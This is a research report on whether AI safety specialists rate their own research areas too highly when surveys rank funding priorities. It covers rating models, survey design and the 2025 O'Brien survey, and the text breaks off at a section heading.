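# Do experts favor their own specialties when ranking AI safety research priorities?

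## What does it mean for experts to favor their own field in a priority ranking?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure, or the pursuit of aims their makers never intended. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies fund this research and have to choose among many kinds of it. One common way to choose is to ask researchers which areas deserve the money and average their answers into a ranking. But nearly all of these researchers work in one of the areas they are ranking. Experts favor their own field when they rate it higher than its merits warrant, compared with how they rate other areas.

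### Why funders ask specialists

Specialists' judgment already helps decide how a good deal of money is spent. The Alignment Project, a fund that the British government launched with partners in July 2025, pays for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund has reached £27 million, and its first round drew more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101, expert reviewers and a moderation board reviewed the full proposals, and 60 projects won grants. An advisory board that includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser leads the project, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

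Officials turn to specialists to judge research they cannot judge themselves. Danielle Li, a management scholar who studied grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), said in Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013) that on a complicated question about neurotoxicology, "you're going to want to ask a neurotoxicologist." The World Health Organization also relied on experts for its *WHO global research priorities for antimicrobial resistance in human health*. It chose a method in which a large group of experts score research topics independently, because it worried that a few vocal experts could decide the outcome of a group discussion.

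Rankings could also help AI safety funders choose what to support. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the good overviews of the field describe research directions without ranking them. They argued that without a ranking, funders may follow the most visible laboratories and current fashion, and miss less publicized work that would do more good.

### What a survey asks

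The lists of research areas are long, but five examples show their range. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon or break into a computer network. AI control covers safeguards, such as monitoring, that should hold even if a model is working against the people in charge of it. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check, for instance by having two models argue in front of a human judge. Model security protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft.

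O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 specialists how much they agreed with two statements about each research area. The first, which measures importance, is that resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The second, which measures tractability, is that about $10 million of additional investment over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

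Respondents answer on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). The surveyors average the answers for each area, then multiply mean importance by mean tractability to get a promise score, which can reach 25. They rank the areas by this score. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, for example, averaged 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, which gives it a score of 19.7 and fourth place.

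Other exercises use different methods. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had 14 experts at a workshop score projects for importance and seven other experts score the effort each would take. They divided importance by effort, then by the number of existing efforts plus one, which moved crowded projects down the list. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi survey of 272 experts, in which respondents see the group's earlier answers before rating again. The survey covered the severity of each risk but not its tractability, so a funder cannot use the results directly as a list of research to fund. The formulas differ considerably, but all three exercises rely on average scores from the particular people who took part.

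### Five specialists and one budget

Suppose a foundation has $50 million and asks five specialists, one from each of the five areas above, how to divide it among those areas. Each specialist proposes $18 million for their own field and $8 million for each of the other four.

Each field at this table has one insider, a respondent who works in the area being rated, and four outsiders, who do not. When the foundation averages the five sheets, every field gets $10 million, an even split it could have made without asking anyone. It does learn that at least four of the respondents are mistaken, since each says their own field deserves the largest share and at most one can be right.

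Experts may rank their own field highly because they favor it. Kellogg Insight expressed this suspicion, writing that "Scientists tend to like their own fields." Specialists may also benefit when work like theirs is funded. They can favor their field without meaning to, even while trying hard to be fair.

The definition compares a person's marks with each other because some people give high marks to everything. A control researcher who marks every area 5 does not favor control, while one who marks control 4 and everything else 2 may well do so, even though 4 is not an extreme mark. The definition also refers to what the area's merits warrant, which nobody knows for certain. The $18 million on a specialist's sheet is therefore a sign of possible favoring, but other causes can produce the same figure.

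### Conviction, knowledge and the make-up of the sample

The specialist may have joined the field because they believed it mattered most. Someone who compares the five fields, decides that interpretability matters most and takes a job in it will also give it the largest share. The $18 million then reflects the same judgment that led to the job.

In this way, whole surveys can select for people with strong convictions. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) reported answers from 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The organizers cautioned that the sample probably leans toward people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention. Saeri and colleagues made a similar point about experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk. They also noted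 that their respondents rated only risks within their own areas of expertise, where they may be especially concerned.

Insiders' early conviction can bias their average rating of their field, even if everyone judges honestly. Suppose a hundred newcomers each rate the five fields, with some error, and join the one they rate highest. Those who join interpretability will include a disproportionate number of people who overestimated it. On their first day they already rate the field higher than the others do, and on average somewhat too high. Only insiders whose early conviction was mistaken favor the field as defined above, but their answers look the same as those of insiders whose conviction was sound.

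Experts also know more about their own field. The security specialist may be able to name four projects that $18 million would finish, but may have no idea what scalable oversight researchers would do with the same sum. In that case, the specialist's high score for security could be accurate, and the errors would be in the low scores that each expert gives to unfamiliar fields.

In *Experts prioritize osteoarthritis non-surgical interventions from Cochrane systematic reviews*, nine experts, including five physicians and two physiotherapists, ranked treatments for the joint disease. The paper acknowledges that the physicians may have favored drugs and the physiotherapists physical therapy, but also that professional background may have made the ratings better informed. Nine respondents were too few to tell which was the case, and both could be true. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in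 Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

The make-up of the sample is a different sort of thing, because it belongs to the group and to no single respondent. Go back to the table and replace the security specialist with a second interpretability researcher, who fills in the sheet in the same pattern as everyone else. Interpretability now averages $12 million, security $8 million, and the other three fields stay at $10 million. Nobody has become more partial than before and no field has changed. In general, if a share *s* of the people who rate an area work in it, then

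mean rating = *s* × (insiders' mean) + (1 − *s*) × (outsiders' mean).

The formula also shows that the insiders' share, *s*, affects an area's average only if insiders and outsiders rate the area differently. If insiders rate it one point higher, raising their share from 10% to 60% lifts the average by half a point, whether the higher ratings come from favoring their own field, conviction or superior knowledge.

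Researchers who study survey methods treat the choice of respondents as a separate source of bias. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* lists the overrepresentation of one specialty among the faults of Delphi panels, whose members are rarely chosen at random. In the summit survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. One commenter objected that the organizers had largely invited people of one outlook, who the commenter thought represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. The person who ran the survey agreed that the event selected for an outlook, but doubted that the reading material sent to attendees had swayed them much.

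### How it differs from a financial conflict of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest, from the US Institute of Medicine, covers any circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. Financial ties are the clearest case, and *AI Security Priorities* contains an example. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second on the paper's list of most cost-effective priorities. The authors disclosed that Irregular could profit from such recommendations and that Irregular researchers had helped design the paper's method. The reviewers received this disclosure before they began.

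An academic who has spent ten years on interpretability and owns no shares would have nothing to declare on a financial disclosure form. Bero and Grundy (2016) defend this in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*. They argue that investigators can sell shares but cannot give up their disciplinary training, and that money pushes consistently toward the sponsor while intellectual interests push in unpredictable directions. The second argument fits own-field favoring badly, because if specialists do favor their own fields, which is an empirical question, the direction is predictable.

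Most writers on medical ethics disagree. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) found that 96% of 206 articles treated non-financial interests as conflicts, but this is a count of opinions, and close to half of the articles were editorials, letters or commentaries. More usefully, the review observes that expertise and such interests tend to grow together, so the people with the fewest such interests are also likely to know the least. A firm loses little by barring a shareholder from a vote, but barring everyone with a stake in an area of AI safety from ranking it would remove the people who understand it.

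Favoring one's own field can overlap with a financial conflict of interest, because a specialist whose field rises in a ranking may win larger grants, which pay salaries. Still, disclosing shareholdings and consulting fees would reveal very little own-field favoring.

### What is at stake

A ranking meant to inform funders about research fields may largely reflect which experts answered. In *AI Security Priorities*, slightly higher marks from a few experts could change the ranking substantially. Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted the marks 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of their scoring guide. With 14 experts scoring, one person who marks a project 5 instead of 4 raises its average by 6.4 points, and two people raise it by 12.9. The project ranked first for importance averaged 46.89 and the one ranked tenth averaged 35.20, a difference of 11.7, so two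 experts favoring their own field could move a project from tenth place to first. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but the published averages alone would not reveal it.

The other concern is that larger fields will usually supply more survey respondents. AI safety research areas differ enormously in how many people work in them. The main machine-learning conferences, for example, have hundreds of papers on interpretability and a handful on AI control. If respondents from a large field rate it higher than outsiders would, it rises in the ranking, attracts more money and researchers, and supplies even more respondents to the next survey. Funding would then follow field size, which is close to the outcome O'Brien and colleagues hoped a ranking would prevent.

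A funder can also make the opposite mistake and discount high ratings that insiders give because they know their field well. Doing so would throw away the best information in the survey, and would most hurt a neglected area with a few well-informed supporters.

The rest of this report covers how to tell favoring one's own field from knowing it better, what surveys of AI safety specialists can show about this, and what happens in other sciences when experts rate whole fields or review work close to their own. It then considers three remedies: giving experts' answers more weight in their own area, having them skip that area, or balancing the mix of respondents. It ends with what the evidence supports.

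## How can favoring one's own field be told apart from knowing more about it?

The $18 million that a specialist proposes for their own field may reflect partiality, better knowledge or both, and the amount alone doesn't show which. It helps to compare what each explanation predicts. Partiality should grow when more money is at stake, for instance, while judgments based on better knowledge should hold up against later events.

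### Why insiders rate their own field higher

Specialists may gain when their own area wins money and attention. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), who studied grant reviewing at an American medical school in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, point out that such an interest can affect even how much effort a reviewer puts into reading. If self-interest explains specialists' high ratings of their own area, those ratings should rise with what the rater stands to gain. They should be higher when a funder will act on the ranking than when nobody will, and higher among researchers who need the next grant than among those with secure posts.

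Judges in Olympic winter sports score athletes from their own country higher than the other judges do. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that the difference appears to vary with the stakes, how closely people scrutinize the event, and how much room the scoring leaves for taste. Judges don't know more about their compatriots when the stakes are high, so knowledge alone cannot explain that pattern.

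Someone who joined a field out of conviction should rate it highly from the start, before winning any grant and regardless of who reads the survey. Like-minded people in other areas should also rate it highly. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) lists reasons why reviewers may favor the work of people close to them, including membership of the same "school of thought" and similar tastes on soft criteria such as significance. If control researchers who think about AI risk the way interpretability researchers do also rate interpretability highly, the school of thought explains the rating better than the researchers' jobs do. Conviction should also affect ratings of importance more than ratings of tractability, because importance depends on a view of what could go wrong.

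People may also favor a field because they hear about it every week, though this effect is harder to identify. If so, outsiders who publish with insiders should rate the area nearly as highly as insiders do, even though they gain little from its success. Boudreau and colleagues tested something related with reviewers of medical grant proposals. Among reviewers who had never published on the disease in question, about half had a coauthor who had, and they scored proposals no differently from those without such a coauthor. This is weak evidence against the idea that people come to favor a field through their coauthors, at least for medical proposals.

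Working in a field can also make its obstacles harder to see. Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* used the German technology Delphi survey of 1993 and the Austrian one of 1998. It attributed top experts' optimism to their involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to make a technology work and get people to adopt it. Such experts sincerely expect too much, so the way to catch the error is to check later whether the progress they expected has happened.

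An insider may also know of promising unpublished results. If so, the insider should be able to name them, outsiders should raise their ratings after seeing them, and the gap between insiders' and outsiders' ratings should narrow after publication. Insiders who know more should also rate some projects in their area high and others low, whereas insiders acting out of self-interest would tend to raise their ratings of all of them.

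### Why insiders sometimes rate it lower

Expertise can also lower a rating. Drawing on research into how experts think, Boudreau and colleagues argue that experts notice more in a proposal than others do, and that the extra things they notice may be mostly faults. A summary often makes a project's merits plain, while weaknesses in feasibility or method take training to see. For example, an interpretability researcher may know that a much-praised technique failed when someone tried it on a second model. This should make both junior and senior insiders harsher. In a 2016 study of 1,044 reviewers, Gallo and colleagues found that those who rated their own expertise higher tended to score more harshly. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020), which cites that result, found at most marginal evidence of the same tendency among about a sixth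 as many reviewers.

Rivalry can also pull ratings down, because a competing proposal may take money and attention from the reviewer's own work. But researchers in the same area share an interest when whole areas compete for funds, so rivalry should matter more in grant review than in a ranking of broad areas. It could still matter in a ranking of narrower areas. O'Brien and colleagues asked about sub-areas, including iterated distillation and amplification, a proposed method of scalable oversight. A researcher committed to a different method, such as having models debate each other, has a reason to rate it lower.

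Insiders also know how slowly the work goes. Someone who has already spent two years on a problem may doubt that two more years and $10 million would achieve much, while an outsider sees no obstacle. This should lower insiders' tractability ratings but not their importance ratings. Because the promise score multiplies the two, a surveyor who looks only at that score can miss the disagreement. For example, outsiders who rate an area 4.0 on both questions give it a score of 16.0, and insiders who rate it 4.5 for importance and 3.6 for tractability give it 16.2.

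All of these causes can affect the same person, so someone may strongly favor their own field and still show a gap near zero because their awareness of its flaws cancels out the favoring.

### A model of the rating

To measure the gap at all, a surveyor first has to remove the effect of general generosity. MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, start from a model that the statistician R. A. Fisher developed for crop trials. Each score is the sum of the true value of the thing assessed, the assessor's general leniency or severity, and random noise. Adding a term for insiders gives:

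rating = rater's generosity + area's merit + own-field gap (if the rater is an insider) + noise.

Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, fitted a model of this kind to 29,383 scores from top-level freestyle skiing in the halfpipe, allowing for the quality of each run and each judge's severity in each season. When every judge's score counted toward the result, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the rest of the panel gave for the same run. This gap was about a sixth of the typical spread among judges scoring one run. Among men, the gap was 0.64 points in finals and 0.21 in qualifying, which fits Zitzewitz's finding about stakes.

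To see how the model works for research areas, suppose equal numbers of interpretability and evaluation researchers rate the importance of both areas, and their average ratings are as follows.

| | Rating of interpretability | Rating of evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Evaluation researchers | 3.8 | 4.3 |

The better comparison is between the ratings that the same people gave to the two areas, because how generously they rate affects both ratings and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Comparing insiders with outsiders one area at a time would mislead. Interpretability researchers seem more partial on that comparison, because they rate their own area 0.7 higher than outsiders do, while evaluations researchers rate theirs only 0.3 higher.

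- Interpretability researchers put their own area 0.5 ahead (4.5 − 4.0). In the model this equals the gap plus interpretability's lead in merit over evaluations.
- Evaluation researchers also put their own area 0.5 ahead (4.3 − 3.8). This equals the gap minus interpretability's lead in merit.

Adding the two lines cancels the difference in merit and leaves twice the gap. That total is 1.0, so the gap is 0.5. Subtracting one line from the other shows that the two areas have equal merit. The 0.7 and 0.3 differ because interpretability researchers are 0.2 points more generous in general. If generosity averages zero across the two groups, each area has a merit of 3.9. An interpretability researcher then gives interpretability 3.9 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 4.5, and the other three ratings can be calculated the same way.

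The calculation assumes that both groups favor their own area by the same amount, but the four numbers aren't enough to confirm this. Each of the following interpretations fits the table exactly.

| Gap for interpretability researchers | Gap for evaluation researchers | Merit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The areas are equal |
| 1.0 | 0 | Evaluations lead by 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.0 | Interpretability leads by 0.5 |

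In the second reading, evaluation researchers are perfectly neutral and their area really is better. Ratings from a third group with no stake in either area, perhaps control researchers, would help decide between the two readings. If that group rates the areas equally, and one trusts its judgment, the first reading is correct.

### Why a positive gap does not prove bias

The "merit" of 3.9 is only as reliable as the outsiders' judgment, because it is their rating adjusted for generosity. Suppose both areas really deserve 4.4, and outsiders rate them lower because they know only the published work. Insiders would then be exactly right and outsiders half a point too low, but the ratings would be the same as before. The 0.5 gap is the amount insiders overrate an area plus the amount outsiders underrate it, and any split between the two fits the data. A larger survey would measure the gap more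 precisely but would not show how much of it comes from each group.

Peer review of conference papers has the same problem. Some researchers suspect that reviewers give a paper a higher score when it cites their work. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (2022) points out that reviewers know their own work best, so they easily notice when a paper wrongly omits it but may miss the same fault when the omitted work is someone else's. Uncited reviewers could therefore give lower scores even if no reviewer cares about being cited, and a simple comparison of cited and uncited reviewers would make their better knowledge look like bias.

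Outsiders can also adjust their ratings based on how they expect insiders to rate. Zitzewitz found that ski jumping judges compensate for the national bias of others on the panel. If evaluation researchers mark interpretability down because they expect its researchers to overrate it, the measured gap will overstate the insiders' bias. If outsiders instead trade favors by raising each other's areas, the gap will understate that bias.

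Separating bias from knowledge requires a measure of merit that does not come from the raters, and research priorities rarely have one. Weinberg (1964) looked for one in *Criteria for scientific choice*, where he asked how governments should choose among fields that are "often incommensurable," such as high-energy physics and oceanography. He proposed judging a field by its technological, scientific and social merit. He held that, other things being equal, the field with the most scientific merit is the one that contributes most to its neighboring fields, so the judgment rests partly with people outside the field.

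Victor Weisskopf of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, replied in *Two open letters*. He accepted all three criteria and even the definition of scientific merit, but he rejected Weinberg's conclusions about high-energy physics, Weisskopf's own field. He may have been protecting his field, or he may have known better than Weinberg, who worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, what it contributed to neighboring fields. We can't tell which from their agreement on the criteria.

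Telling favoritism from knowledge is harder in AI safety because the importance of research depends on the harm it is supposed to prevent. Boudreau and colleagues note that the true quality of even a single grant proposal is hard to establish after the research is finished. Danielle Li, who studied the NIH, told Kellogg Insight that it is often impossible to separate people's information from their preferences.

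### Survey designs that isolate the gap

A surveyor can at least measure the gap cleanly, and the most useful step is to have everyone rate the same set of areas. If interpretability researchers rated only interpretability and evaluation researchers only evaluations, the example would have only two numbers, 4.5 and 4.3, and nobody could tell whether the difference came from the merit of the areas, the generosity of the raters or their partiality to their own field. MacKay and colleagues prove that raters can be compared only if a chain of jointly rated items connects them. Rescaling two unconnected groups to the same average does not solve this, because one group may have rated better areas.

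Overlap also makes scores more accurate. MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors scoring 3,000 items on a 100-point scale. With two assessors per item, plain averages missed the true value by about ten points. Fisher's method cut the error to about six points with two or three assessors per item, while plain averaging needed more than six assessors to do the same. The simulated assessors differed in severity as much as the items differed in merit, so a survey with milder differences in severity would gain less from the method.

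Surveying three areas is much better than surveying two, because if specialists from all three rate every area, any two groups share an area that both rate as outsiders. The surveyor can use those shared ratings to estimate a separate gap between specialists' and outsiders' ratings for each area, without assuming that the gaps are equal. Such a survey asks people to rate areas they barely know, and O'Brien and colleagues encouraged respondents to skip those. Skipping makes sense for accuracy, but the outsiders who still rate an area may be close to specialists themselves, which shrinks the gap.

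Researchers can compute a gap only if the survey records each respondent's specialty. A single label per person leaves out a lot, because people change areas or work in two at once. Asking for current and past areas, and roughly how much time respondents spend on each, would show how much of an insider each person is. Boudreau and colleagues measured intellectual distance on a continuous scale by comparing the standard subject keywords of a proposal with those of the reviewer's publications. With such a scale, researchers can also check whether ratings jump for the work closest to the rater's own, as Boudreau and colleagues would expect if self-interest were behind the ratings. In a small field, though, specialty and seniority together may identify a respondent, and people who think a funder or colleague could recognize them may answer less frankly.

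Outsiders who volunteer to rate interpretability probably think better of it than those who don't. If the surveyor assigns areas to respondents at random, as Boudreau and colleagues did with reviewers and proposals, enthusiasts cannot choose what to rate. Each respondent can also rate a small part of a long list, because the random overlaps still link the raters to one another. The surveyor should also give everyone their own area, since a small area might otherwise get no insider. But the surveyor cannot randomly assign who becomes an interpretability researcher, so this method gives a trustworthy estimate of how differently insiders and outsiders rate an area but does not show who is right.

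Forced rankings and fixed budgets, such as $50 million to divide, keep generous respondents from giving everything the top mark. A budget also avoids the ceiling of a five-point scale. Oversight of AI agents averaged 4.67 for importance in the 2025 survey, so an enthusiast could rate it only a third of a point above the average. However, the foundation can see a $10 million gap in the five specialists' budgets but can't tell from them what caused it.

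People may also exaggerate their preferences when dividing a budget. In a laboratory experiment by Puppe and Rollmann, which Krumer and colleagues describe, participants with different preferences divided a budget among public projects. They reported their preferences honestly more often when the outcome was the group's median than when it was the average, since one extreme answer shifts a median much less than an average.

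### Tests that reach the cause

Changing people's incentives without changing what they know can help separate favoritism from knowledge. A rule change in halfpipe skiing happened to do this. From the 2018/19 season, the organizers dropped the highest and lowest scores for each run, so a judge who inflated a compatriot's score had less influence and risked having that score publicly struck out. Krumer and colleagues found that the extra points judges gave compatriots fell from 0.365 to 0.125, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Judges knew their compatriots as well as before, so the drop suggests that much of the earlier gap was favoritism.

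The fall of 0.240 has a standard error of 0.168, so chance could have produced it. The panels also grew from five judges to six in the same season, but Krumer and colleagues calculate that the extra judge could account for a reduction of at most 20%, and they observed 66%. A survey of research priorities could test for self-interest by telling a random half of the respondents that a funder will use their answers and the other half that the answers are for research only. If the gap were larger in the first half, self-interest would explain the difference. If it were the same in both, the gap could still come from conviction, knowledge, or a habit of favoring one's own field regardless of audience.

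Surveying the same researchers before and after they change fields holds their character and general outlook steady. Suppose a researcher rates evaluations and interpretability every year and moves from evaluations to interpretability in year three. If their rating of interpretability rises before the move, conviction probably led to the job. If it rises afterward, the job changed the rating, either by giving them a stake in the field or by teaching them more about it, and the timing doesn't show which. Moves that people did not choose, such as when an employer closes a team and reassigns its staff, are the most informative because conviction did not cause them. This method needs repeated surveys of the same people, and probably only a few of them will change fields between rounds.

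Later outcomes are the only test that measures merit from outside the ratings. Where they exist, a researcher can test, as Li did for NIH grants, whether insiders favor related work regardless of its quality or are better at telling good work from bad. But the outcome must not depend on the ratings. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an early draft of that study, describes two equally good proposals, one of which wins funding through a reviewer's bias. The winner can then publish more, which makes the bias look like good judgment. Citations have a similar flaw, because established scientists attract them simply by being established. The problem could be worse for whole research areas, because a high rank brings money, the money pays for papers, and the papers seem to show that the area deserved its rank.

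Tractability is the easiest rating to check against outcomes, because the survey question already concerns measurable progress over two years. A surveyor could ask all respondents to predict particular results, such as whether a monitoring method will catch a stated share of planted sabotage attempts by a certain date, and then compare insiders' errors with outsiders'. If insiders predicted more progress and were right, they would have shown that they knew more, and if they were wrong, they would have shown the optimism that Tichy described. Limiting the questions to work whose budget is already fixed would keep the ranking from influencing the result. Importance can't be tested this way, because nobody can observe the disasters that an unfunded research area would have prevented.

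## Can surveys of AI safety specialists show whether respondents favor their own areas?

To show whether respondents favor their own areas, a survey has to compare how specialists in an area and other respondents rate it. No published survey of AI safety specialists appears to report ratings in a way that allows this comparison. The most detailed ranking of research areas, by O'Brien and colleagues, includes almost no ratings from people outside the area being rated. Its results still give some clues, and a 2026 survey of AI risks comes closer to a test.

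### How the 2025 survey chose its raters

O'Brien and colleagues divided technical AI safety research into 20 categories and 105 narrower areas, and revised the list after consulting about 15 experts. From December 2024 they invited 515 researchers to rate the areas, but only 53 answered. They mainly approached people who had been lead author on the papers picked as examples of each area, so the likely raters of an area included those whose work had been used to define it.

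Respondents ticked the categories that matched their expertise, then rated the three to seven areas in each. Only those who ticked scalable oversight, for instance, saw and rated its five methods, including debate between models. This was a practical choice, because the surveyors estimated ten minutes per category and rating all 20 would have taken more than three hours.

The 53 respondents produced 546 assessments, about ten each, or roughly two categories per person. Each area received an average of five, and O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question. This removed every area in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. The surveyors had spread their invitations about evenly across categories and contacted 45 more people for categories with few responses, but responses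 were still uneven. When only insiders rate an area, it gets no score unless enough of them reply.

Very few people rated even the top-ranked areas. Research on forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first, with a promise score of 21.25. Three people rated its importance, all giving it a 5, and four rated its tractability. Evaluations of whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ranked second, with three raters. If one of those raters had scored the area one point lower on both questions, its promise score would have dropped from 20.2 to 17.3 and it would have ranked fourteenth. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional.

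### Why these answers cannot reveal a gap

In the rating model, every insider's rating includes both the area's merit and the own-field gap. If only insiders rate an area, nobody can separate the two. Debate's average importance rating of 4.1 could reflect a merit of 4.1 with no gap, or a merit of 3.6 with a gap of half a point. Surveying another hundred debate researchers would make the average more precise but wouldn't help choose between these explanations.

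The survey by O'Brien and colleagues asked about respondents' own work only by broad discipline, and 84% of those who answered that question chose either machine learning and AI or computer science and engineering. An interpretability researcher and a specialist in evaluations would probably have given the same answer. O'Brien and colleagues say anonymity prevents them from confirming whether experts were biased toward their own research, but that is a smaller obstacle than the broad question, because an anonymous form can still ask people what they work on.

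The surveyors have one record of each respondent's specialty, the categories that person ticked. But respondents rated only categories they had ticked, so there are no outsiders' ratings to compare with the insiders'. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that future surveys ask respondents for their areas of expertise and use the answers in the analysis. That would help only if some respondents also rated areas outside their expertise.

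A few respondents may have rated methods in their own category that they don't work on. For example, a debate researcher who ticked scalable oversight also rated reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which trains one model on another model's judgments. If the form had asked which of the five methods each person worked on, the surveyors could have compared how debate researchers and other oversight researchers rated debate. With about ten people in that category, the comparison would have been rough, but it would have required only one extra question.

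### Does uniform bias leave the ranking intact?

O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to answer in their own areas partly "to reduce respondent bias by making it more uniform across areas". Their reasoning is presumably that if each area is rated by its own specialists, bias raises every area's rating by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Insiders make up nearly all the raters of every area, so the design does keep a field with sixteen respondents from getting a larger boost from its own specialists than a field with four.

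An equal gap also leaves the order of importance ratings unchanged, except near the top of the scale, where an area that deserves 4.8 can gain only 0.2 before reaching the maximum of 5. The order of promise scores can change because the promise score multiplies importance by tractability. Adding half a point to an area's importance rating raises its promise score by half its tractability rating, so areas rated more tractable gain more.

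This can reverse the order of areas with similar scores. Research on getting AI agents to reward one another for cooperating ranks 56th, with 3.00 for importance and 3.75 for tractability, for a score of 11.25. Work on preventing a model from copying its own weights to another computer ranks 58th, with 4.00 and 2.75, for a score of 11.00. If insiders in every area overrated importance by half a point, the corrected scores would be 9.4 and 9.6, and the second area would rank higher.

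Bias that raises every area's score equally matters more to a reader who uses a cutoff than to one who uses the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues treat an average of 4 or more as a sign that an area is important or tractable. If bias raised every average by half a point, many more areas would reach that cutoff, and a funder would overestimate how many good opportunities the field has.

The argument's more serious weakness is that nobody has shown the gaps to be equal. Researchers enter some fields because they fear a catastrophe and others through ordinary training in machine learning. Some depend on grants, while others draw salaries from AI companies. These differences could easily make one group of insiders more partial than another, and a small difference in partiality could move an area many places in the ranking. If the three people who rated the weapons evaluations overrated them on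 both questions by a quarter of a point more than other insiders overrated their own areas, subtracting that excess would drop the area from second place to ninth.

Three of the top five areas are evaluations for particular dangers: weapons, cyberattacks, and deception or scheming by the model. All three belong to one category, and each had three or four raters per question. Nobody from another category rated them, so if those few raters were unusually enthusiastic about their own line of work, that would have shaped the top of the list. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that this kind of research is underfunded relative to its importance. They note that an earlier survey of governance practices also ranked dangerous-capability evaluations highly. This is somewhat reassuring, though the two surveys may have drawn on people with similar views.

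Comparisons within a category are more reliable. The same people rated all the areas in it, so generous raters and loyalty to the category as a whole raise every area's score alike. Ten people rated the importance of debate, averaging 4.1, and ten rated reinforcement learning from AI feedback, averaging 3.1. Assuming they were the same ten, explaining the whole one-point gap by loyalty to debate would require something like five of them working on debate and each overrating it by two points. A funder can therefore trust the order of the five oversight methods more than the ranking of oversight against model security.

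### What the results hint at

O'Brien and colleagues report that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, which they read as a strong signal of opportunity. The result could also reflect partiality, with nearly everyone finding something worth funding in their own field. The survey's introduction told respondents that the results would guide funders, so they had a reason to give encouraging ratings.

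However, a group of moderately favorable raters with no partiality could easily produce this figure. Suppose a respondent has a one-in-three chance of giving any area high marks on both questions, independently of the other areas. Someone who rates ten areas then has a 98% chance of doing so at least once, and 52 out of 53 is 98%. People also tend to work on problems they consider important and solvable, and their judgment is sometimes correct.

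The lowest-ranked areas seem to be evidence against respondents favoring their own specialties. One of the 20 categories covers the general theory of deep learning, which tries to explain why neural networks learn as well as they do. Its four areas ranked near the bottom, although the three people who rated each one had selected that category as matching their expertise.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank out of 76 |
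|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 2.67 | 3.33 | 68 |
| Double descent and overparameterization (why very large models still generalize) | 2.00 | 3.33 | 74 |
| Implicit bias of optimization algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 75 |
| Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 | 2.33 | 76 |

An average of 2 on the importance question means "disagree", so these respondents, on average, did not think that solving the problems in their chosen category would do much to prevent severe harm from AI. This rules out the simplest form of the suspected bias, in which specialists always give their own field the highest rating.

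This result doesn't rule out that respondents favor their own fields. A theorist who gives 2 to an area that deserves 1 overrates it by a point. The wording of the questions also worked against theory, because a theorist may love the subject for what it explains and still admit that it will not prevent a disaster. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that asking about $10 million over two years puts slow research at a disadvantage. The three raters may not have worked mainly on theory. Respondents could tick as many categories as they liked, so a researcher in another field who knew some theory could have ticked this one too.

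Ratings of interpretability also suggest that people who share a category do not all promote it. The field's central technique, feature and circuit analysis, traces which internal parts of a model produce a given behavior. Seven people rated its importance, with an average of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Seven whole-number ratings can have that average and variance only if at least one is a 1 and at least one is a 5. So at least one person who claimed expertise in interpretability strongly disagreed that the technique would significantly reduce severe harm. That person might be an insider disappointed by the method's failures, or a supporter of a rival approach within interpretability.

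The list also contains two nearly identical areas in different categories, so different kinds of specialists rated them. Evaluations of a model's cyber abilities, in the category on evaluation design, averaged 4.50 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Work on quantifying the cyber threats from advanced models, in the category on cybersecurity, averaged 4.25 on both. If evaluators were much more partial to their own work than security researchers, the difference would probably be wider. But each average comes from four people, some of whom may have ticked both categories, and one rater changing a score by one point could account for the quarter-point difference. This is weak evidence that the two groups are similarly partial, and it doesn't show how partial either group is.

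### A panel that saw the whole list

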